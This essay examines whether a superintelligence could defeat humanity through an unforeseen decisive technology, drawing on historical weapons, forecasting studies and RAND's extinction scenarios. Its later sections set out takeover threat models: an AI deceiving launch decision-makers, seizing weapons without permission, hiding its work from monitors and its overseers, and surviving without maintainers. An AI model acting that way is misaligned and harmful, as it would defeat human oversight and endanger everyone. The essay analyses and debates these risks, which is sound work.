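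Three African battles suggest how the size of a gap in weapons affects the result. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia spent years buying modern rifles and artillery, some of them from Italy. His much larger army then routed an Italian invasion force at Adwa in 1896, and Ethiopia stayed independent for another forty years. The gap was wider for the Zulus, who fought mainly with spears and old muskets. At Isandlwana in January 1879, about 20,000 Zulus overwhelmed a British camp of some 1,800 soldiers and auxiliaries, but Britain sent reinforcements and broke the kingdom by July. At Omdurman in 1898, a Sudanese army of about 50,000 attacked a British-led force that had machine guns and modern artillery. Roughly 11,000 Sudanese died, compared with about 50 soldiers on the other side.

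| Conflict | Attackers' main technical advantage | New to the defenders? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenochtitlan, 1520 | Steel, horses, guns | Fairly new | Defenders expelled the Spaniards |
| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | The same, plus armed sailing boats | No longer | City fell |
| Tunmen, 1521 | Ships and guns | Partly | Portuguese withdrew |
| Inca empire, 1532 | Steel, horses, guns | Yes | Pizarro captured the emperor |
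| Isandlwana, 1879 | Fast-loading rifles, field guns | Mostly not | Zulus won the battle, lost the war |
| Adwa, 1896 | Small | No | Ethiopians won the war |
| Omdurman, 1898 | Machine guns, artillery | No | Defenders crushed |

The defenders won a war when the gap in weapons was narrow, only a battle when it was wider, and nothing when it was widest. These cases are hand-picked and cannot establish a rule, but they fit Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that a large enough gap decides the outcome. They fit the claim about surprise much less well, because the Zulus had traded for guns for decades and Sudanese armies had faced machine guns before Omdurman. Peoples with unequal weapons have often been neighbours or trading partners, and a first contact as abrupt as Pizarro's with Atahualpa is unusual.

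A defender of the argument can fairly answer that only the widest gaps are relevant, because a superintelligence would be further ahead of people than Britain was of Sudan. But battles like Omdurman show the effect of a lead in weapons, so using them as models assumes that a superintelligence's lead in thinking would become a lead in weapons.

### From gunpowder formulas to siege guns

Gunpowder is a better example of a technology nobody could have foreseen, at least over a long enough period. A Chinese military manual of 1044 gave formulas for it, mainly for bombs and incendiaries. By 1132 Chinese soldiers were using fire lances, tubes that shot flame at close range. Metal guns appeared in China by the late 13th century and in Europe by the 1320s. At first they did little damage to strong walls, but in 1453 Ottoman guns broke through the walls of Constantinople, which had protected the city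 for a thousand years.

Nobody who read the gunpowder formulas in 1044 could have predicted the siege of Constantinople in 1453. But the city's defenders knew about cannon and had some of their own. The man who cast the largest Ottoman gun had first offered his services to their emperor, who could not afford him. Within about a century, Italian engineers had developed low, thick walls with angled bastions, and sieges became slow again.

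Gunpowder supports premise 2, since a decisive technology was still undiscovered in the early Middle Ages. But it also suggests that such a technology need not arrive all at once. Each generation of defenders could see most of what the next would face, and some had time to prepare. A superintelligence would have to get from discovering a technology to building a decisive weapon before its opponents noticed, which nobody did with gunpowder.

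### Whole societies and single minds

None of the winning sides owed its weapons to greater intelligence. Townsend, following the biologist Jared Diamond, traces the Spanish lead to farming. Parts of Eurasia had protein-rich wild plants that made settled farming worthwhile thousands of years earlier than in Mexico, and the larger settled populations that resulted produced more inventions. Cortés inherited steel and could not have invented it himself, and the Aztec ruler Moctezuma's lack of it was not a sign of stupidity.

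The conquests are therefore evidence about what a technological lead does once somebody has it, but not about whether a cleverer mind could create one, which premise 3 requires. The modern army that meets the cavalry of 1825 would also run out of shells and fuel within weeks, because no factory then could make more.

A superintelligence might accumulate such knowledge much faster than people did. At the ten thousand times normal speed that MIRI suggests, it could do 409 years of thinking, the span from the Chinese gunpowder formulas to the fall of Constantinople, in 15 days. But people also spent those centuries refining saltpetre, casting barrels that burst, and trying guns against walls, and the 15 days do not include that work.

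Japan shows that technological development can be compressed to some extent. Portuguese traders brought guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. According to a Japanese chronicle of 1606, a local smith copied the barrel but could not make the screw that closed its end until a Portuguese smith showed him how the next year. Within about thirty years, Japanese armies had guns in large numbers. Japan covered five centuries of development in a generation because it had a finished gun to copy and excellent smiths. The Mexica also had captured weapons to study, but they had no ironworking and did not manage to copy them.

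A superintelligence would have no finished example of an undiscovered weapon to copy, so it would have to invent the weapon as well as build it. But it would start in a world with factories and laboratories far better than anything in 16th-century Japan. It might also be able to order what it needed from the people it meant to defeat, whereas the Mexica could not order gunpowder from Seville.

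## How far decisive weapons were foreseen

The weapons of the two world wars are a better test than Spanish steel of whether people can foresee a decisive technology. The Mexica could not have foreseen steel, because they had no contact with the people who made it, but the states that fought the world wars read one another's scientific journals and copied one another's machines.

Foreseeing a weapon can mean knowing the scientific principle behind it, imagining the device, predicting roughly when somebody will build it, or predicting how it will change war. The history of the atomic bomb shows how someone can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

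### The atomic bomb

In 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive atoms give off at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as the same weight of material in any chemical reaction. Their estimate was public 42 years before the bombing of Hiroshima, though nobody in 1903 knew how to release the energy quickly.

H. G. Wells read Soddy's popular book on radium and used it in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which airmen drop "atomic bombs" on cities by hand. His bombs keep exploding for weeks. He set the war in 1956, eleven years after real atomic bombs were used, and had the ruined nations form a world government in response.

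Scientists were often more doubtful than Wells. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane correctly forecast wind power in the 1920s but doubted that nuclear power would be viable, according to Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact*. In September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the atom was talking "moonshine".

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. He had read Wells's novel the year before. Within weeks he thought of the chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, each of those could set off another atom, and the number would keep doubling. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but he did not know which element would work. On 21 December 1938, after his candidates had failed, he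 wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent.

Only days earlier, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split, a process they called fission. Enrico Fermi had probably split uranium in Rome in 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anybody took her seriously, and leading nuclear physicists misread the evidence for four years.

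Within months of understanding fission, physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Most still expected it to be impractical or enormous. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, in a letter Szilard helped to write, that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to come by boat. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb made from a rare form of uranium would need pounds of it rather than tons. Their figure was too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the weapon.

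The Frisch–Peierls memorandum, written five years before the first test, is also the best early forecast of the bomb's effect on war. Frisch and Peierls warned that wind would spread the radiation, that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, and that no shelter could be relied on. They thought the most effective reply would be to threaten the enemy with a similar bomb, which is a fair description of nuclear deterrence.

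German and Japanese physicists also knew the principle of the atomic bomb. According to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), Germany led atomic research in the 1930s but never became fully interested in the weapon, whereas Roosevelt gave it top priority after the United States entered the war. In 1943 a committee of Japanese physicists told their navy that a bomb was possible, but that even the United States probably could not build one during the war. Werner Heisenberg, one of the German physicists in captivity, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima in August 1945.

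Japan's physicists misjudged when the bomb would be built, but a correct forecast would not have given Japan a defence. The bomb therefore supports premise 4, that defenders could not counter a decisive technology in time, but counts against the idea that such a technology must be unforeseeable.

### The tank, poison gas and radar

Wells also imagined the tank. His story *The Land Ironclads* (1903) has armoured machines, each about a hundred feet long, crossing trenches and winning a battle in a morning. An Austrian officer, Günther Burstyn, designed a smaller one in 1911, and the Australian engineer Lancelot de Mole sent a design to the British War Office in 1912. The Austrian and British armies rejected these designs. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, and many broke down before they reached the German lines. By 1940 every major army had them. France and Britain together had at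 least as many as Germany, but the Germans surprised them by massing their tanks and coordinating them by radio, and France fell in six weeks.

Several governments foresaw poison gas and agreed at The Hague in 1899 not to fire shells designed to spread it. Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915. A deserter had described the preparations about a week earlier and handed over a protective mask, but Allied commanders did little. The gas opened a gap several miles wide, but the German command had expected so little from it that there were few reserves to send through. Soldiers improvised masks within days, and defences against gas kept improving. After the war, many forecasters overestimated gas and predicted that bombers would drop it on whole cities. Britain had handed out about 38 million masks by the autumn of 1938, but nobody dropped gas on British cities.

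The principle of radar was also old. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that detected ships by reflected radio waves, but navies showed no interest. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was a reasonable forecast for anyone who did not expect radar, because listeners on the ground got too little warning of fast aircraft. According to *Radar*, an American account of science in the war, the new sets meant that attackers could no longer hide in darkness, fog and cloud.

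Germany already had good radar in 1939, when it sent an airship along the English coast to investigate a line of tall masts. The crew picked up radio signals but did not recognize them as radar. Experts can evidently overlook a technology they already have when someone else builds it differently.

| Weapon | Principle known | Device imagined | Date predicted | Effect on war predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
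| Atomic bomb | Energy by 1903, fission by early 1939 | 1914 | No, most experts thought it too far off | Partly, and very well by 1940 |
| Tank | Yes | 1903 | No | Overrated for 1916, underrated for 1940 |
| Poison gas | Yes | Before 1899 | Only days ahead | Underrated in 1915, overrated afterwards |
| Radar | 1904 | 1904 | No | Hardly at all |

### How well forecasts score

Anyone can choose four weapons to suit an argument, so researchers get a fairer picture by collecting forecasts made before a certain date and checking all of them.

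In 1937 a committee under the sociologist William Ogburn published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a survey of coming inventions for the United States government. A newspaper summary, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists the thirteen inventions that the committee thought planners should study at once, including television, plastics, air conditioning, synthetic rubber, facsimile transmission and the mechanical cotton picker. Most became important. The committee also asked whether the cotton picker would drive Southern farm workers into Northern cities, which it later helped to do.

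But most of the thirteen already existed in some form, and none was a weapon. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees complains that the study missed nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft, rockets and computers. Frank Whittle ran his first jet engine in England the same year the study appeared.

Ogburn's committee also estimated how long inventions take to become important. For nineteen useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913, it found an average of 24 years from the first working model or patent to practical use, another 14 to commercial success, and another 12 to important use, or about 50 years in all. The United States, at war, had atomic bombs by 1945, eleven years after Szilard's 1934 patent, whereas the committee's average would have put the important use of nuclear energy around 1984.

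Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked predictions by Americans and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Experts did little or no better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits the history of the tank and poison gas.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations as very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications succeeded, but no other field did better than about 50 per cent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, cautions that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations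 were, so there is no way to tell how surprising the successes would have been.

The best evidence about weapons comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sets of writings from the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A technology counted if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put it on sale or tried it in service.

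The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors, communications and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, protection and weapons averaged 0.65. Statements about weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its falling costs and growing power were already obvious in 1967.

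Some choices made the test easier. Kott and Perconti turned heavily qualified forecasts into plain statements, and the scientists often had to guess what a vague one meant. The list also includes both sides of some disagreements. For example, one writer expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. The scientists did not have to judge whether the forecasters had got the year right. Kott and Perconti mention an earlier study by Fye and colleagues that did test dates and found that only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. The gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably has much to do with it being harder to predict when something will exist than to predict that it will.

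People can also predict a device without predicting how much effect it will have. Three of the five sources expected swarms of armed drones that could destroy many ground targets. That was good foresight, but few people in the 1990s expected cheap drones to cause as large a share of the casualties as they have in Ukraine.

Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and any technology too sensitive to check from public sources. More importantly, they counted only technologies that somebody had forecast. They consider it equally serious to fail to predict a technology that did appear, but leave such failures to later research. A forecaster in 1935 could have scored 100 per cent by predicting faster aircraft and thicker armour while missing the atomic bomb.

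Even large samples of forecasts contain only things that somebody thought of. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to verify at least 400 forecasts and to test whether their method, time frame or field affected their accuracy. Mulder's *Technology & the Future*, a reader for engineering students, reprints a 1994 review by Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines, who had gathered more than 1,500 forecasts. Most were about small, steady changes, and these seemed to do best unless something from outside the field upset them. Close-knit fields tended to repeat the same forecasts for years, and the reviewers suspected that specialists who read only one another's work would miss wider possibilities.

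### Jumps in progress

Another measure of surprise is how far an invention departs from the earlier trend. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. From gunpowder onwards, that rate would have doubled the power of explosives about every 600 years.

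No one could have predicted the atomic bomb by extending the trend in explosives, but Rutherford and Soddy's 1903 estimate gave roughly the right scale for the jump because it came from physics. AI Impacts likewise attributes the jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

There was no similar jump in explosive energy per dollar. AI Impacts puts the price of TNT at about $10,400 a ton in 2014 dollars. The same explosive energy from the first atomic bombs cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT does not include the rest of a conventional bomb. It suggests that the first atomic bombs gave the United States the new ability to destroy a city with one aircraft, but not cheaper explosions.

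The study of explosives is part of a wider investigation, which AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* describes as a collection of cases meant to show how likely sudden progress in AI is. The investigation covered nearly forty trends and found ten events that clearly moved some measure of technology more than a century ahead. Several were military, including the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918.

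People can sometimes see a jump of this kind coming. Another of the ten was the George Washington Bridge, which had nearly twice the span of any earlier bridge when it opened in 1931. New Yorkers had watched workers build it for four years. The people of Paris, by contrast, at first thought that an aircraft too high to see was bombing them. AI Impacts measured how abruptly technology improved, which does not show whether opponents foresaw a weapon, since they may watch an abrupt improvement being developed or fail to notice a gradual one.

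### Mirror bacteria

A danger can also go largely unnoticed even when its principle is well known. Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each main kind. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* argues that such bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and that no countermeasure could protect whole ecosystems. It describes the risks as "largely overlooked", and most of the group had been sceptical before they studied the question. They estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. Members of the group later gave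 a range of 10 to 30 years in a piece for Think Global Health.

The idea of mirror life was old. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* traces the science to Louis Pasteur's discovery of mirror-image crystals in 1848, and the fiction to a 1950 Arthur C. Clarke story about a man who is turned into his own mirror image. In 1992 two Purdue University chemists, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, warned in a letter that escaped mirror life would have a built-in immunity to attack from normal life. Their letter had little effect. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million to a project that aimed to make mirror cells, and some of its scientists later signed a new warning about mirror life.

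The principle was in textbooks and a correct warning was in print, but for three decades almost nobody examined the effect. The case of mirror bacteria supports part of premise 2, because it suggests that grave possibilities can remain undiscovered, or at least unexamined, even when everybody in a field knows the relevant facts. Mirror bacteria are a poor model for a decisive strategic advantage, however, because whoever released them could not control where they spread.

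This case also shows that people can identify a danger before anyone can create it. Identifying this one took a group with expertise in immunology, ecology, plant science and synthetic biology, because no single field had all the relevant facts. An AI that had read the literature in all of those fields could make such connections sooner, and so could an AI that people had asked to look for dangers.

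### Hindsight, fiction and secrecy

People compile lists of surprising weapons after the weapons have worked. Historians then look for the clue that experts should have noticed, and usually find one. Forecasters call a discovery that makes a weapon believable its "Hahn–Strassmann point", after the two chemists in Berlin. Citizendium's *Futures studies* gives the example of solid-fuel missiles for submarines, whose Hahn–Strassmann point was chemical research that the US Navy began funding in 1947. A Navy study identified it as the turning point in 1968, eight years after the missiles entered service. In 1947 the research would have looked like one promising project among hundreds.

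Fiction gets too much credit for foreseeing weapons, because writers have imagined a vast number of them and readers remember the few that came true. Between the wars, newspapers wrote about death rays at least as eagerly as about atomic energy. Britain's Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anyone who could kill a sheep with a ray at 100 yards, and nobody collected it. In 1935 the ministry asked the radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt about death rays. His team calculated that such a weapon was impossible but that radio waves might detect an aircraft, which led Britain to develop radar.

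Counting Wells as right is also generous. His bombs burned for weeks, unlike real ones, and he had a scientist first release atomic energy in 1933, which matches the year of Szilard's idea only by luck. His prediction was also not independent of the outcome, since Szilard had read the novel and later said that it influenced him.

Secrecy distorts the record in the opposite direction by making experts look more ignorant than they were. Several governments were already developing radar when Ogburn's committee published its survey in 1937, and none would have told him about it. Coates, Mahaffie and Hines left out all confidential company forecasts and admitted that these might have been the most successful.

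The secrecy around a weapon can also reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. In March 1944 a story in *Astounding Science Fiction* described a uranium bomb so accurately that counterintelligence agents visited the magazine's editor, John Campbell. The author, Cleve Cartmill, had relied on what physicists published before the papers stopped. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war spending, knew less than Flyorov or Cartmill. In 1943 he asked about the project's huge factories, agreed to a request to leave them alone, and learned their purpose in detail only after he became president.

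### What the scientists needed from the state

Those factories illustrate Lee's point in Understanding AI that the wartime scientists needed governments to enrich uranium for the physicists and to intercept the German messages that Turing and others decoded at Bletchley Park. AI Impacts cites an estimate that the Manhattan Project cost about $26 billion in 2014 money, with 90 per cent spent on building factories and producing nuclear material. In October 1941 Turing and three colleagues had to write to Churchill personally because they were short of clerks and typists, and Churchill ordered his staff to give them what they wanted.

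The scientists also had no control over how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction, and about seventy others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. Officials did not show Truman the petition before Hiroshima.

This is good evidence that a new weapon can strengthen whoever already controls the factories. It is less clear that an inventor could never turn somebody else's factories to a different purpose. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, secretly passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first test in 1949 used a close copy. He needed no factories of his own because he worked inside a project that had them. But his spying shifted power from the United States to the Soviet Union, while he gained none himself and went to prison.

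An AI in Fuchs's position could be more dangerous if it could direct work that the project's managers didn't understand. That could happen only if the managers trusted the AI and failed to check it, so Lee's objection depends on how well people would supervise the AI systems they used for research.

### When the inventor is more capable

New weapons rarely came as a complete surprise to the great powers of the twentieth century. Experts usually knew the principle behind a weapon, and someone had usually imagined the device. Experts were much worse at predicting when a weapon would arrive and what effects it would have, and those errors were serious enough to lose campaigns.

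People of similar ability rarely surprise one another completely, because they learn the same science and notice the same opportunities. In early 1939, groups in France and the United States independently confirmed within weeks of each other that fission releases extra neutrons, and physicists in Germany, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union soon considered a bomb. Several countries invented radar separately for the same reason.

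A superintelligence would also begin with that shared science, so people might be able to follow its first steps, but it would not need to publish them. Rutherford and Soddy's estimate, Noddack's suggestion and Hahn and Strassmann's result were all in print before any government began a serious bomb project. If one machine had made the later discoveries privately, outsiders would have had only the estimate of an energy that nobody could release. A faster thinker would also leave less time between the first clue and the finished weapon, and forecasters have been worst at predicting timing, even when the clues were public.

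The record also contains only weapons that people managed to invent, so any too difficult for humans to invent would not appear in it. The lack of unrecognisable weapons in the history of the world wars is therefore weak evidence that none exist, though it also gives no reason to think that they do.

A superintelligence would find it harder to hide physical work than its thinking. Making the material for the first atomic bombs took tens of thousands of workers and a noticeable share of America's electricity. Defenders watching for activity on that scale could become suspicious without understanding the weapon. They would have much less to notice if the weapon needed only an ordinary laboratory, or if the orders for its parts looked routine.

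## The demand for a concrete pathway

Sceptics ask people who expect a superintelligence to defeat humanity for a *concrete pathway*, a sequence of steps, each of which can be checked, by which an AI could gain a decisive advantage. They want something similar to what Frisch and Peierls provided in March 1940, when they explained how an atomic bomb would work, what it would do to a city and roughly how much uranium it would need, although nobody had built one.

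### Newton and the iPhone

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the objection by imagining Isaac Newton brought to the present and handed an iPhone. Newton had split white light with a prism and explained gravity, but he never separated chemistry from alchemy and knew nothing about electricity. He would see the phone glow, hear it play church music and find his own *Principia* on its screen, and he would not be able to explain any of it.

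Newton would not know the phone's limits, either. He had never heard of a battery, so he might expect the phone to work forever, as a prism does. Because it could make light without fire, he might think it could also turn lead into gold.

Brooks thinks that when an imagined technology is far enough beyond their own, people do not know its limits, so they can credit it with any power and nobody can refute them. When he doubted that people should fear machines as capable as humans, his opponents told him that he did not understand how powerful such machines would be, a reply that he says "is not an argument".

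In a cartoon by Sidney Harris, a scientist has filled a blackboard with equations, and the middle step reads "then a miracle occurs". A colleague suggests being more explicit about that step. A sceptic could make the same objection to the argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, it invents something, and it wins, because the argument doesn't specify the invention.

Newton could also have underestimated the phone. If someone had only described it to him, he would probably have denied that it could let him talk to a person in China. The story shows that he could not separate the phone's real powers from imaginary ones, which is equally a reason to doubt confident predictions that a future technology will or will not be decisive. Newton could at least have learned one of the phone's limits by waiting for the battery to run out, but nobody can test a device that does not exist.

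Parts of the essay are now out of date. Brooks wrote that AI had been stuck on reasoning and common sense for fifty years, and that a program able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Chatbots now answer such questions easily. But his complaint about magic does not depend on that forecast.

Brooks also predicted that no evil superintelligence would arrive without warning, because less intelligent and less hostile machines would come first and people would adapt to them. Events so far fit the prediction that weaker machines would come first. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some AI agents have already acted maliciously on their own, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. It is still unknown whether people will adapt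 in time.

### What would count against the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would show it to be false. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the critique among the main replies to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Defenders of the argument can answer that a forecast is testable without a mechanism, as long as its outcome and conditions are definite. The forecast that the chess engine Stockfish will beat a club player doesn't specify the moves, yet it would be refuted if Stockfish lost. By that standard, the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable, because it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. But building one to test the claim would be reckless,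 and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to record the result.

Premise 2, that undiscovered decisive technologies exist, is harder to test. Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can refute a bare claim that something exists, because nobody can look everywhere. His example was the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets, recited in the right way at the right time and place, will summon the Devil. Failed attempts can't refute this claim, because an untried sequence might still work.

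A claim can have good evidence behind it even when nobody can give the specifics. Security engineers assume that every large program contains flaws nobody has found. They cannot name the flaws, but decades of discoveries show that they are nearly always right. There is no comparable record of anyone using technology to defeat a whole civilisation from a small beginning.

The claim that some technology could defeat humanity is easier to test if it includes limits, because without them it rules out nothing. For example, suppose the claim is that some technology could do this within a year, starting from an ordinary laboratory. That would look less likely if AI systems ran ordinary laboratories for years and their most powerful inventions always turned out to need large factories.

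Evidence about the other premises could arrive before anyone builds a superintelligence:

- Premise 1 would look weaker if much abler AI systems kept losing realistic war games to less able opponents with more resources.
- Premise 3 would look weaker if AI-designed drugs and materials still needed as many rounds of slow experiment as human designs do.
- Premise 4 would look weaker if AI monitors regularly caught plots that testers had told more capable systems to hide.

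A defender could reply to each of these results that a true superintelligence would do better, and might be right. But if defenders give that reply to every unfavourable result and count every favourable one as evidence, nobody can test their forecast. They could avoid this by saying beforehand which results would change their minds.

### Risks that nobody can examine

The philosopher David Thorstad, of Vanderbilt University, has criticised how effective altruists estimate such dangers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members worry about human extinction. Thorstad says they place more and more confidence in the risks that scientists can say least about, a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable".

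Estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord fit this description. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. He put the risk from asteroids at about 1 in a million, natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, but engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI at 1 in 10.

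In *David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Bio(un)ethical, Pierson and Gibert put a defence of this pattern to him. Researchers can show that asteroids are unlikely to kill everyone, but they cannot yet do the same for AI, so most of the remaining worry ought to be about AI. A simple case shows what is right about this. Suppose ten possible causes each have a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, or roughly 20 per cent in total. If scientists rule out eight of them, the total falls to about 4 per cent, all of it from the two causes that nobody could examine, even though neither has become more likely.

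Thorstad accepts that any large risk would have to come from exotic sources. But he thinks people should also lower their estimates for the two sources that remain, because the other eight seemed plausible until somebody checked. How far to lower them depends on why the other eight proved implausible. Some reasons, such as the rarity of large asteroids, have no bearing on AI. But people are also numerous, scattered and adaptable, which would make them hard to kill by any means.

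A person can also expect further study to be reassuring and still reasonably worry until it is done. For example, someone might think there is a 90 per cent chance that study would show a risk to be negligible and a 10 per cent chance that it would show the risk to be 50 per cent. Their present estimate should then be about 5 per cent.

Thorstad has demanded a stated threat most directly in the case of engineered pandemics. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) examines Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 and finds that Ord supports it with familiar facts about laboratory leaks and old weapons programmes, followed by questions about what might happen once more people can make pathogens. Thorstad objects that questions are not arguments. A reader replied that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023, and that nobody can have evidence from 2085 yet.

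Thorstad had also found it hard to get effective altruists to tell him what the threat was. Some said they could not describe it because the description might help an attacker. He asked a senior member of the movement why they did not tell the CIA instead, and got no reply.

People have good reason to keep instructions for weapons secret, but outsiders cannot tell a secret argument from a missing one, so they should not give much weight to an argument they cannot see. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 found a reasonable compromise. They explained in public why such organisms could evade the body's defences and what remained uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot appeal to secrecy about unnamed technologies, because they do not claim to know the details.

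### RAND's three scenarios

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tried to work out the steps by which AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three were sceptical about the danger. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

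The team's report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), first considers three ways AI might cause a nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could take control of weapons without permission. But even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed. The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons.

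Vermeer and his colleagues worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. They could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, nor rule it out.

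The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, in which an AI would arrange for industry to make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic produced each year, could make the Earth too hot for anyone to live on. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that AI's role in causing it is unclear.

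In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers

Vermeer says an AI would fail without all four, but he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that has them, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

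The study is less reassuring than its sceptical starting point suggests. Sceptics asked for a concrete pathway to extinction, and RAND came close to giving them one that uses chemistry that industry already understands. That pathway is a poor model for a sudden victory with secret technology, though, because the AI would have to hide factories producing millions of tonnes of gas. The report mostly considers the scenarios one at a time, but it acknowledges that a determined attacker might combine them and that the survivors of one disaster would be less able to withstand the next.

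### Losing without dying out

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of such dangers, replied to RAND a month later. It objected that nothing would confine an advanced AI to the three fields the researchers had chosen. It also did not think that trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves was a promising method for the researchers to use. A reader answered that the first step should be to name a strategy the researchers had missed.

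The Observatory's other objection does not rely on unnamed methods. Conquerors seldom kill everybody, because they only need to break resistance. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take its time doing whatever else it wanted, including killing everyone.

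The Rotterdam figure understates the force that Germany needed. Its army had already occupied much of the Netherlands, it threatened to bomb other cities, and thousands of soldiers had died on both sides. An AI would need some equivalent of that army. Still, the general point is sound, and it affects how to read the RAND study. By counting survivors, Vermeer and his colleagues measured how hard humanity is to exterminate. An AI could win a conflict with far fewer deaths, so their results provide little evidence about how hard humanity is to defeat.

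The comparison is also worrying because if all of humanity surrendered, it would have no allies elsewhere. The Dutch government escaped to London, and other countries' armies freed the Netherlands five years later.

### The story of Sable

When people expect a superintelligence to win, critics attack the details of any pathway they describe and accuse them of believing in magic if they refuse to describe one.

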